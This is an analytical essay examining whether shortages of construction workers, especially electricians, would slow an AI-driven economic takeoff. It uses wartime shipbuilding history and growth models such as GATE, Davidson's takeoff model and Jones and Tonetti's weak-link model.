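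Whether it could do so again depends first on repetition. Data centers resemble Liberty ships more than nuclear plants do, because campuses such as Abilene consist of a series of similar buildings. If crews learned at the shipyards' 16% rate, the eighth building in a series would take about 41% fewer hours than the first, and the 64th another 41% fewer than the eighth. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice. Schedules at Abilene overlapped, so crews began later buildings before they had finished learning from earlier ones. New chip generations change the power and cooling every year or two, much as the Victory ship changed the work in the yards. Construction crews also leave their cranes, workshops and layout behind each time they finish a campus, whereas shipyard workers kept theirs from one ship to the next. The savings that depended on the yard itself could carry over mainly through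 factories that make parts of the building.

Experience also spread imperfectly between companies. The seven yards that delivered fewer than 100 Liberty ships needed about 1.6 million labor hours for each of their first ten, compared with 1.1 million at the larger yards, though all of them were building essentially the same ship. Data center owners today each have their own designs and contractors, so the industry may learn much less from building hundreds of data centers than a single builder would.

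Power plants and transmission lines fit the shipyard model less well. Factories build the gas turbines, but the foundations, piping and grid connections differ from site to site, and transmission lines have to cross varied terrain. Starting construction before the design is final, as builders did at Abilene to save time, also risks the kind of rework that hurt nuclear sites. Data centers don't have to meet nuclear safety rules, so the nuclear record is probably a worst case for them. It is more relevant to plans to power them with new reactors.

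Spare labor is the condition most clearly missing in 2026. Unemployment in American construction was 3.6% in October, compared with about 15% for all workers in 1940 and 18% for construction workers in 1975. The present is closer to Australia's boom, when companies mostly moved experienced people around and paid more for them. A takeoff could change this if AI systems replaced many office workers, as in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Many people would then need jobs and lack a trade, as in 1940, when thirty-day courses made sense for the shipyards.

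How quickly workers can be trained also depends on the skill. Shipyards could teach flat welding in weeks because a bad weld in a section on the ground is easy to see and redo. Electricians do 18% to 40% of the site labor at data centers, compared with under 7% in the shipyards, and their mistakes can be fatal or stay hidden until testing. Only the simplest electrical tasks, such as pulling cable, would be as easy to separate from the rest of the trade as flat welding was.

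The wartime government also had powers that no data center owner has. Because it bought most of the ships, it could impose one design, set wage standards across a whole coast and secure a promise not to strike. Today, several technology companies bid against each other for the same electricians, and no committee stops them from poaching workers. A shipyard in 1942 could train a welder for thirty days and count on government orders until the war ended, but contractors who take on apprentices today have no such guarantee.

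## Do models of explosive growth include construction labor?

The best-known models of explosive growth have only one kind of labor, so they don't track the number of electricians or other construction workers. Growth economists usually also combine all buildings and machines into a single quantity of capital. A shortage of pipefitters can't affect the results unless the modeler represents it another way, such as by adding a cost for building quickly. This simplification matters little if the question is whether explosive growth is possible at all, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen in a particular five-year period.

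### GATE and its single line of tasks

The most detailed of these models is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys computing power, which is used to train and run AI. AI then takes over tasks that people used to do, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner decides each year how to split the world's output between consumption and investment, so as to make people as well off as possible over time. In the runs summarized in Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), world growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent 3% a year while AI is taking over tasks, and most of the gains arrive over roughly a decade.

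GATE measures AI progress in effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training an AI, adjusted upward as algorithms improve. It places all economically useful tasks on a line, from the one that needs the least effective compute to the one that needs the most. The share that AI can do depends on how far along the line the largest training run reaches:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

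Here C is the effective compute of the largest run, C₀ is the level at which automation starts to spread, and C₁ is the level at which AI can do every task. Below C₀, the share of tasks automated stays at about 10%, which Epoch AI chose to match current spending on running AI. With the default settings, C₁ is 10^36.5 operations and C₀ is about 10^30.6, so each tenfold increase between them automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Letting an AI think for longer can make up for a training run about 300 times too small.

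Epoch AI's model does not distinguish writing a contract from wiring a switchboard. Once the training run is large enough, AI in the model can do electrical work without robots. In its current documentation, Epoch AI takes no position on which tasks AI will automate first, and it acknowledges that the model ignores bottlenecks in physical tasks that need robots. In the announcement, it gives this omission as a reason for some unrealistic results. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which is about a hundred times the $200 billion that Epoch AI uses as its starting figure for spending on compute.

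### Workers who switch jobs at once or never

GATE combines the work that people and AI do on every task into one quantity of labor:

labor = (average over all tasks of workers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. Epoch AI sets ρ at −0.65, so σ is about 0.61. When σ is below 1, every task is needed, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output.

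GATE gives users two options for what happens to people whose work AI takes over, and the choice affects how much the remaining tasks hold back growth. By default, these people spread evenly and immediately over the remaining tasks. In the alternative, they never work again, and the number of people on each remaining task grows only with the population, at 0.25% a year.

Suppose AI does 80% of tasks in unlimited quantity and the stock of capital has not changed. With the default settings, output is about 14 times what it would be without AI if workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, and 5 times if they never move. Output is higher with immediate movement because each remaining task gets five times as many workers. If electrical work were one of those tasks, the 821,000 electrician jobs in the United States would immediately become 4.1 million. Reaching that number through training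 would take about 12 years at the fastest plausible rate. The option in which workers never move is too slow, since it would add 1.3% to the number of electricians in five years, while training could double that number.

Epoch AI calls instant movement a relatively aggressive assumption and no movement an extremely conservative one, but expects the choice to make only a modest difference to the overall path of growth. That is probably true within the model, because rising compute soon automates the remaining tasks anyway. It is less likely to hold if those tasks need robots that someone has to build.

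Among the model's limitations, *GATE* lists retraining, job search, the difficulty of moving between regions, and the distinction between manual and cognitive work. Epoch AI considers the last of these especially important because AI has made slower progress in the physical world. The planned extensions include more realistic retraining.

GATE also leaves out the particular tasks needed to build data centers, an omission that is not on the list but matters more for construction. Its output is a single good, which the planner can consume or turn into machines or compute. Even with the no-movement option, a shortage of electricians would therefore reduce output in general, whereas in reality it would hold back data centers and power plants in particular.

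### Can a charge for haste stand in for electricians?

GATE does make it expensive to expand computing power quickly. Growth models often include an adjustment cost, the extra cost of adding capital quickly instead of slowly. For compute, the equation is:

spending = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute, H is the amount of compute a dollar buys, and x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the stock. The timescale a (two years by default) sets how fast the stock can grow before the speed becomes expensive, and the exponent χ (4 by default) sets how steeply the cost rises after that. The premium for speed is the spending divided by what the same compute would cost with no adjustment cost.

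| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost per unit, relative to a world without adjustment costs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |
| 300% | 100 times |

The 30% row is the cost of standing still, because Epoch AI assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year. Going from 100% to 200% doubles the compute added but multiplies total spending by almost eight, so the cost rises much faster than quadratically. (The documentation's own example of an adjustment cost seems to be the wrong way round. With χ at 2, a at one year and spending equal to the value of the stock, it says that about 70% of the money is lost. The equation implies that about 73% of it turns into compute and 27% is lost.)

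To justify these numbers, Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI set the exponent high because advanced chips rely on a supply chain that is hard to expand, with specialized machines and chemicals.

A user worried about a shortage of electricians could raise these settings. With a timescale of four years, the top of the permitted range and about the length of a short apprenticeship, doubling the stock multiplies the cost per unit by 39 instead of 10. GATE also has a milder adjustment cost for all other capital, which Epoch AI sets partly from estimates for the British economy between 1970 and 2000. If builders were sometimes scarce in those years, the estimates already reflect it. For an ordinary amount of building, this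 is a reasonable way to include construction labor.

GATE's charge for rapid growth works less well for a build-out many times larger, because the charge depends on growth relative to the existing stock, while the number of workers needed depends on the gigawatts built that year. Suppose the United States starts with 10 GW of AI data centers and doubles its capacity every year, with no improvement in chips. The price in GATE would be ten times normal every year. At 2.4 electrician-years per megawatt, the work would occupy 3% of American electricians in the first year, 23% in the fourth and 94% in the sixth.

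GATE's added cost for rapid growth can also be too high, because it applies to compute rather than buildings. If an owner replaces old chips with new ones that do twice the work on the same power, compute doubles and the model includes the added cost, even though the swap requires little work from electricians.

In GATE, any speed of construction is possible at some price. But when workers who need four years of training are scarce, most of the extra money in the short run raises the pay of existing workers. The premium for speed in GATE is also lost output, whereas higher wages are income that electricians can spend or save. GATE therefore probably overstates what building faster would cost the world as a whole and understates how firmly a labor shortage could limit the pace.

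The charge depends only on this year's pace, so hiring many apprentices now would not make building any cheaper five years later. Because compute and other capital have separate charges, building data centers quickly does not directly make power plants more expensive, although both need electricians and pipefitters.

Epoch AI calls for future work on limits that the adjustment cost does not fully capture, including electricity supply, chip manufacturing capacity and infrastructure, but it does not mention construction workers.

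### What a separate labor term would look like

The simplest addition to GATE would be a ceiling on construction:

gigawatts added per year ≤ s × E / n

If a quarter of electricians can work on data centers and each gigawatt takes 2,400 electrician-years, the United States can add at most about 85 GW of data center capacity a year today. If the number of electricians doubled every five years, the fastest plausible pace, that limit would rise to about 170 GW a year after five years and 340 GW after ten. Over the decade, the country could add about 1,850 GW, more than the capacity of its existing grid.

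A ceiling like this would still allow a very large build-out. But it rises by about 15% a year at most, so a boom that starts far below the ceiling can grow quickly only until it gets there. Computing power could still grow faster than the buildings as chips improved. A fuller model would have a separate equation for each trade, let the planner pay for apprenticeships and count robots as additional workers.

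*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes another approach, adapting a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo so that physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that skills people find easy, such as moving and grasping, are hard for machines. The paper puts reasoning tasks at 10^11 to 10^13 operations and skilled movement in real time at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. In the model, if the requirement for physical tasks is high enough relative to the computing power available, people continue for a long time to do the physical tasks that hold back growth, and they do so forever if computing power stops growing.

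The size of the gap is debatable, because it partly reflects the computation needed to simulate physics, which robots may need mainly during training, and because it compares a quantity of computation with a rate. Still, GATE could treat the two kinds of work differently by adding a second line of tasks along which AI advances more slowly. This would determine only whether people keep the physical work, while the number of people able to do it would depend on a term like the ceiling.

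### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023), a report written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, has a narrower scope than GATE. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median estimate from 10,000 simulations is 2.9 years, and 80% of the estimates lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

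Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes the visual processing in a plumber's work, but the manual part of that work is harder to place in the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a summary of the mathematics, has three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, computing power and one kind of labor, which grows at a rate the modeler sets in advance. Machines and equipment also perform a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do.

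The fixed share makes output depend partly on physical capital. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work, with no more machines or buildings than today, would raise world output about sixfold and research on computer hardware about a hundredfold. Further growth requires more capital, but the model adds capital by investing some of its output and does not require skilled labor to install it.

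Building time enters these models mainly through assumptions about spending. Davidson assumes that once investors recognize AI's potential, worldwide spending on AI chips will double about every three years. He based this partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. If American data center construction grew at the same pace from 10 GW a year, it would reach the 85 GW ceiling in about nine years if the number of electricians never grew. If that number doubled every five years, the ceiling would rise with it, and construction would reach it in about 23 years. At 4.9 electrician-years per megawatt, the highest rate the site data support, these times fall to about 6 and 16 years. Judging by these estimates, which leave out power plants, a shortage of electricians would hardly affect a three-year takeoff driven by spending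 that grows at Davidson's rate.

Davidson's results for the whole economy are much more exposed to a limit on construction labor. In the median simulation, world output doubles in 2.4 years when AI is two years from being able to do all cognitive work, and in 0.7 years when it is one year away. The skilled construction workforce could at best double in five years. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model has no delays in deploying AI.

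He also lists as a limitation that workers move out of automated jobs without any delay in his model, and he expects this to matter most where AI replaces entire jobs. In his final estimates, he makes takeoff about 30% longer than in the simulations to allow for that delay, slow deployment and the practical work of developing AI. The allowance is a judgment, and it covers research staff as well as the wider economy.

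Later versions of the model do not change how it treats labor. The summary of the mathematics gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years, slightly longer than in the original, but still includes only one kind of labor. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, which Davidson co-wrote, addresses physical work but does not add trades to the simulation.

### Korinek and Suh, and Erdil and Besiroglu

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 scenarios for the transition to human-level AI are mainly about wages. Like GATE, their model ranks tasks by the computation they need, and AI takes over harder ones as computing power grows. In one scenario AI can do every task within 20 years, and in another within 5. Wages depend on which of two effects is stronger. Machines that replace people push wages down, while a growing stock of capital pushes them up by giving each remaining worker more to work with.

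The main model has one wage, because any worker can do any task that people still do. If automation outpaces investment, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and pay falls. But pay for skilled construction workers such as electricians could rise for years while most other pay fell, because an accountant who loses her job can't immediately compete with a journeyman. In the five-year scenario, someone who began an apprenticeship at the start would qualify at about the time AI could do everything.

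Korinek and Suh consider scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce and find that these can worsen the fall in wages. Land and minerals fit that description, but skilled workers fit it only for a while, since a society can train more of them. They behave much like land in a five-year scenario but much more like capital in a 20-year one.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews arguments, so it has no equation for construction to check. Their main argument for explosive growth is that AI would let an economy build more labor. Capital and ideas already grow with output, but the number of people does not. If AI workers can stand in for people, an economy that doubles its output can also double its workforce, and growth can reinforce itself.

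They weigh nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that most are unlikely to settle the question. They still think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, and they list physical bottlenecks in production among the main open questions. Their argument also assumes AI that can broadly replace human labor. In construction, reaching that point is much of the difficulty, because human crews would have to make the robots, chips and buildings that the first such workers need.

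These works are related. Erdil started the GATE project and Besiroglu coordinated it, and staff at Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model. GATE also takes its rule for how automation spreads as compute grows from Davidson. The four works' agreement in treating labor as one quantity is therefore weaker evidence for that approach than four separate decisions would be.

### When one kind of labor is enough

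The modelers have good reasons to keep labor simple. To solve GATE, a computer searches for the best values of 800 numbers at once, covering five choices in each of 160 years. With two extreme options for displaced workers, a formula is enough to calculate where everyone goes. Anything in between is much harder, because the right job for a worker then depends on when AI will take it over. For example, whether to spend four years training an electrician depends on when robots will be able to do the job. Including apprenticeships would also add to the quantities the model has to carry from year to year, for every trade.

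They also lack data. Epoch AI describes adding manual tasks as "highly speculative", because nobody has good measurements of how much economic value comes from physical work or what robots would need to do it. Adding a trade with invented numbers could make the results look more precise without making them more accurate. This is a fair concern, since plausible assumptions about labor rates for data centers differ by a factor of five.

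Another defense is that temporary shortages matter less over decades. A trade that doubled every five years would be 16 times its present size after 20 years. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an online essay on models like Davidson's, also argues that explosive growth does not require AI to do everything. In these models, the slowest-improving task sets the long-run growth rate, but automating the others can still cause a temporary surge in growth.

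But construction would have to expand fastest during the surge. A five-year delay that is small in a forecast for 2075 would take up half of a ten-year growth spurt. Workers also don't always adjust quickly. *GATE* itself cites research on large economic shocks, which typically finds substantial obstacles to moving between industries, occupations and regions.

Models therefore don't need to represent construction labor separately to study whether AI could eventually cause explosive growth, the incentive to invest in AI, or how quickly AI could improve through better software, which needs little building. They do need to represent it to predict growth in a given year of a boom or the pay of a given occupation. These models also can't help with policy toward the trades. GATE lets users test research subsidies, taxes on hardware and limits on large training runs, but it has no setting for apprenticeships.

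| Work | More than one kind of labor? | Can workers change jobs at once? | Does building take time? | Limits the authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | No | The user chooses between at once and never | Only through a cost that rises with the pace of expansion | No manual tasks, retraining, job search or regional moves; power and infrastructure only partly covered |
| Davidson | No, but machines do a fixed share of tasks | Yes | Mainly through the assumed growth in chip spending | No delay in deploying AI or moving workers |
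| Korinek and Suh | Not in the main model | Yes | Only because capital has to accumulate | Scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce may hold back growth and wages |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | No model; they assume AI that can broadly replace labor | Not simulated | Not simulated | Physical bottlenecks in production remain an open question |

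## How much would work that only people can do slow a takeoff?

A shortage of construction workers could do little to slow the first year or two of a takeoff in software, because the chips and buildings the takeoff would use already exist or are nearly finished. The shortage could slow growth in the wider economy a great deal if the work left to people is hard to learn. The size of the slowdown depends on how well other work can substitute for the work that isn't getting done, and on how quickly people can move into the jobs that are short of workers.

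### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

The argument for a fast software loop starts with a fixed number of chips running AI systems that do AI research. If a discovery halves the computation each system needs, the same chips can run twice as many systems to look for the next discovery. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each one takes more work than the last. Economists compare these two effects using the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If this number is above 1, the added research capacity outweighs the growing difficulty and progress speeds up, while below 1 it slows down.

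In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has to improve in both efficiency and capability at once. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does far more of some tasks, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less.

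Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before, and attributes just under half of the growth to better software. This gives a ratio of about 3.5 for capability, well above what a self-sustaining loop needs. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

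The software loop sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two ratios in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability because the data are too poor. The central estimates from earlier research range from about 0.8 to 4, so they don't settle whether the loop would sustain itself either.

### Do experiments need more chips?

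Tadepalli's model counts the computing power needed to run the AI researchers but not the computing power needed for their experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, so a lab with a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips would have a long queue of untested ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two inputs:

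software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this formula, with computing power fixed, ten times as much research labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. A shortage of chips slows research but doesn't put a limit on its speed. There would be a limit in a formula where some tasks are essential and hold back the total no matter how productive the others become. Estimates of how well research labor can replace computing power range from not at all to easily, so the evidence doesn't show which kind of formula is right.

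Some better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. One study that Tadepalli cites retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, and everything else contributed a further 2.6-fold or so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if progress depends on scale this way, we can't tell how much better algorithms alone improve AI by measuring how it improves with more computing power. A software loop on existing chips could then run out of gains sooner than we would expect from Tadepalli's ratio.

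The most direct evidence comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to the company's internal data concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and it gets only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR's tentative guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

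*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, separate from the computing power that trains its main models. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra experiments cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. That would make the software loop more dependent on construction than it looks, because the chips for those experiments need a building and a power supply.

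### What a halt in construction would cost

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation, so in a takeoff that short, only construction crews finishing sites already under way could affect the outcome.

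A slower takeoff leaves more time for a shortage to matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the passage from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

Installed computing power doubles every six months, and productivity rises tenfold along the way. The passage takes about 18 months, of which the second half takes only three. The same equation shows what a shortage of buildings could do:

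| Growth of installed computing power | Length of the passage |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Doubles every year | 22 months |
| No growth at all | 32 months |

Even if all construction and chip deliveries stopped on the first day, the transition would take only 14 months longer. A developer could make up for some of the missing chips by using fewer to serve customers. In this model, using all of its chips for research instead of a quarter would double the pace, as would a year of growth in computing power. But that would leave no chips for customers or safety research.

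This result depends on research productivity rising as steeply as the model assumes. If Tadepalli's efficiency ratio is below 1, research on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows, and continued rapid progress requires new chips and buildings to house them. Construction labor would then matter more with each year of the takeoff. A shortage of electricians cannot keep the software loop from starting in either case.

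### The arithmetic of weak links

An AI system that outdid every human scientist would still need people to build the factories it designed, at least until it had enough robots. The effect on the economy can be worked out from the same rule that GATE uses to combine tasks. Suppose labor is the only input at the start and each task gets the same amount of it. Output is

output = (average over all tasks of x^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

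where x is the amount of each task that gets done and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Set x to 1 for every task, so that output is also 1. Now let AI do a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantity. When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the average is negative, so a very large x adds almost nothing to the average. Only the remaining tasks count. They make up a share 1 − s of the total, and if each has m times as many workers as before, the average is (1 − s) × m^((σ − 1)/σ). Raising that to the outer power gives

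growth in output = m × (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table applies this to an economy in which AI can do 95% of tasks. In the first column of results, nobody changes jobs. In the next, twice as many people work on each task AI can't do. In the last, everyone moves to those remaining 5% of tasks, so each has 20 times as many workers.

| Elasticity σ | Nobody moves (m = 1) | Workers double (m = 2) | Everyone moves (m = 20) |
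|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| About 0.61 (GATE) | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |

Output gains differ by a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom, so σ matters even more than the number of workers who move. In every row, if workers can't learn the remaining jobs, output is a twentieth of what it would be if everyone could.

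Assuming that labor is the only input overstates the gains. With AI doing 80% of tasks, the labor-only formula gives a 12-fold gain if no workers move from those tasks to the remaining ones and a 59-fold gain if all of them do, compared with 5-fold and 14-fold in GATE. The formula also treats AI's output on its tasks as unlimited, although AI needs chips and power that people have to install.

### One task in twenty

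In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that a few tasks AI can't do would hardly hold back growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. He expects that someone would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

This is the top right entry in the table. With σ near 0, all of the 20-fold growth comes from people changing jobs. Binder's claim therefore depends on the assumption that an accountant or a truck driver can take over the missing task.

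If the number of qualified tradespeople doubled every five years, the fastest plausible rate, a 20-fold increase would take about 22 years. Even at the pace of the wartime shipyards, which made the work easier to learn, it would take four and a half years. Binder expects a fully automated economy to double its output about once a year, so it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. At the five-year doubling rate, the trades would grow about 1.8-fold in that time, and with σ near 0, so would output. This also weakens his expectation that the last tasks will soon be automated, because the economy would have grown much less by then.

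The remaining tasks wouldn't all be skilled trades, and people could learn many of them in weeks. But a few hard tasks would be enough to hold output down. Suppose 100 workers each do one of 100 tasks, and AI takes over 95 of them. Four of the other five are easy to learn, and the fifth is electrical work. After five years there are two electricians, and the other 98 people share the four easy tasks. Output has then grown about 2-fold with σ near 0, 6-fold with σ at 0.2 and 150-fold with σ at 0.5. If electrical work were as easy to learn as the other four tasks, output would have grown 20-fold, 42-fold and 400-fold.

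Binder's argument works better for a small sector than for a whole economy. If a quarter of American electricians moved to data centers, that would be 4 to 23 times as many as it takes to build 10 GW a year, without any new training. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers early in the boom. But once the sector had drawn away all the electricians it could, it would have to wait for new ones to be trained.

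Scarcity would also raise pay. In the labor-only formula, the 5% of workers on the remaining tasks would receive all the income, since the other tasks would cost nothing. With σ near 0 and no one else moving into the remaining tasks, each of them would earn 20 times as much as before. Even that raise wouldn't shorten a four-year apprenticeship unless employers also changed how they trained people.

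### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

The most thorough model of weak links is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which first estimates how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and businesses switch to machines when that becomes cheaper. Most of the gain comes after the switch, because machines improve much faster than people.

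There are no official statistics on which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one in each decade. On this measure, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from a third in 1950 to about 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

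To project future growth, they add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of the output funds research, and research leads to better machines and more automation. They set σ at 0.3. They chose a low value partly because the share of national income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would presumably have spent more of their money on them.

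Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, though in practice something the model leaves out would prevent this. That explosion happens only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If a few percent of those tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the delay from weak links at 75 years.

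Their list of tasks that people will probably do for at least several decades includes rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, and playing professional sports.

Their slow forecasts don't depend on training being slow, because workers in the model move to the remaining tasks immediately and do all of them equally well. At the historical rate, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, so the number of people on each task that is left needs to grow by about the same percentage. Electrical contractors grew their workforce by 1.4% in 2025, and apprenticeships could support far faster growth.

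Training matters at the pace of a takeoff. As long as capital's share of income is steady, growth per person in the model is approximately

growth ≈ 0.5% + 1.43 × (share of remaining tasks automated each year)

In the model that Jones and Tonetti use to argue for a slow transition, income could grow 30% a year only if machines took over about 21% of the remaining tasks every year and the number of workers on each task still done by people grew at the same rate. A trade that doubles every five years grows about 15% a year, which would support income growth of about 22%. Skilled trades could therefore expand fast enough for very rapid growth, but not quite fast enough for explosive growth of 30%.

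The numbers are less certain than the reasoning. In an earlier version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimated that automation would raise output 19% by 2060, rather than the later 13%, and warned that ChatGPT's estimates were the least reliable part of their results. When they tested halving ChatGPT's automation rates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in American business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. By May, slides for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put growth in the fast case at 13% in 2040.

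### What the critics say

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model assumes research improves machines equally at all tasks. In reality, a scarce, expensive task would attract research aimed at it. The objection applies well to construction. If electricians earned many times their present pay, companies would spend heavily on factory-built wiring and on robots.

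The essay's other main objections are that the model has no separate loop for AI improving itself and no digital workers who could stand in for scarce people. Both would speed up research and office work, but digital workers can't do physical tasks such as pulling cable. Adding them would mostly raise s, the share of tasks that AI can do, and leave the number of people on building sites unchanged. Another of the essay's suggestions is more useful for the trades. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but in practice better tools often make a person more productive. An electrician who gets twice as much done with good tools produces as much as two electricians, without the apprenticeship needed to train a second one.

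The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast case. It attributes nearly all of the gap to its forecast that robots will do general labor as well as a typical person around 2030, and argues that Jones's data end too early to show how much more general AI has become. Once robots can do this work, the blog expects shortages of energy and other inputs to limit growth, while human labor hardly matters. If the forecast is right, the value of σ also matters much less, because few of the weak links would still be human. The disagreement is then about when robots will reach that level, which past automation rates can't settle.

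Other economists have found that takeoff could be faster even if the weak links remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that in a model by Davidson and three other economists, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, faster automation raises the chance of an eventual explosion. By their rough formula, growth would eventually explode even without a rising population if machines took over at least about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year, barely above the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti measure.

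Jones has largely kept his position. In an essay with the same title as his slides, he accepts that AI could accelerate growth, but argues that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In the slides, he adds the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 contest that showed they could work.

The critics have the stronger argument about which tasks matter. Jones and Tonetti measure the whole economy, including its large school and hospital sectors, while Binder points out that a boom in physical production doesn't depend on automating doctors or babysitters. A takeoff could therefore happen with many weak links still in place. But it would depend on construction, because the boom would consist largely of building things. Electrical work would also be a larger share of the necessary tasks than it is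 in the economy as a whole.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages, and Bara's costly physical tasks

Restrepo's growth model, which Marc Bara adapts in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from AI that can do any human job given enough computing power. The amount of a task that gets done is

task done = human labor + computing power / α

where α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker.

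That cost could set a high ceiling on an electrician's wage. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, replacing one hour of an electrician's work would take about 278 hours of chip time and cost about $560. Electricians would keep their jobs at any hourly wage below that, and the ceiling would fall as chips became cheaper.

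Bara raises α for physical work, in some cases to infinity. His version also gives each skill its own limited supply of workers, which resembles a shortage of electricians more closely than GATE's single pool of labor does. But the supply never grows, so the model can't show the effect of training more workers.

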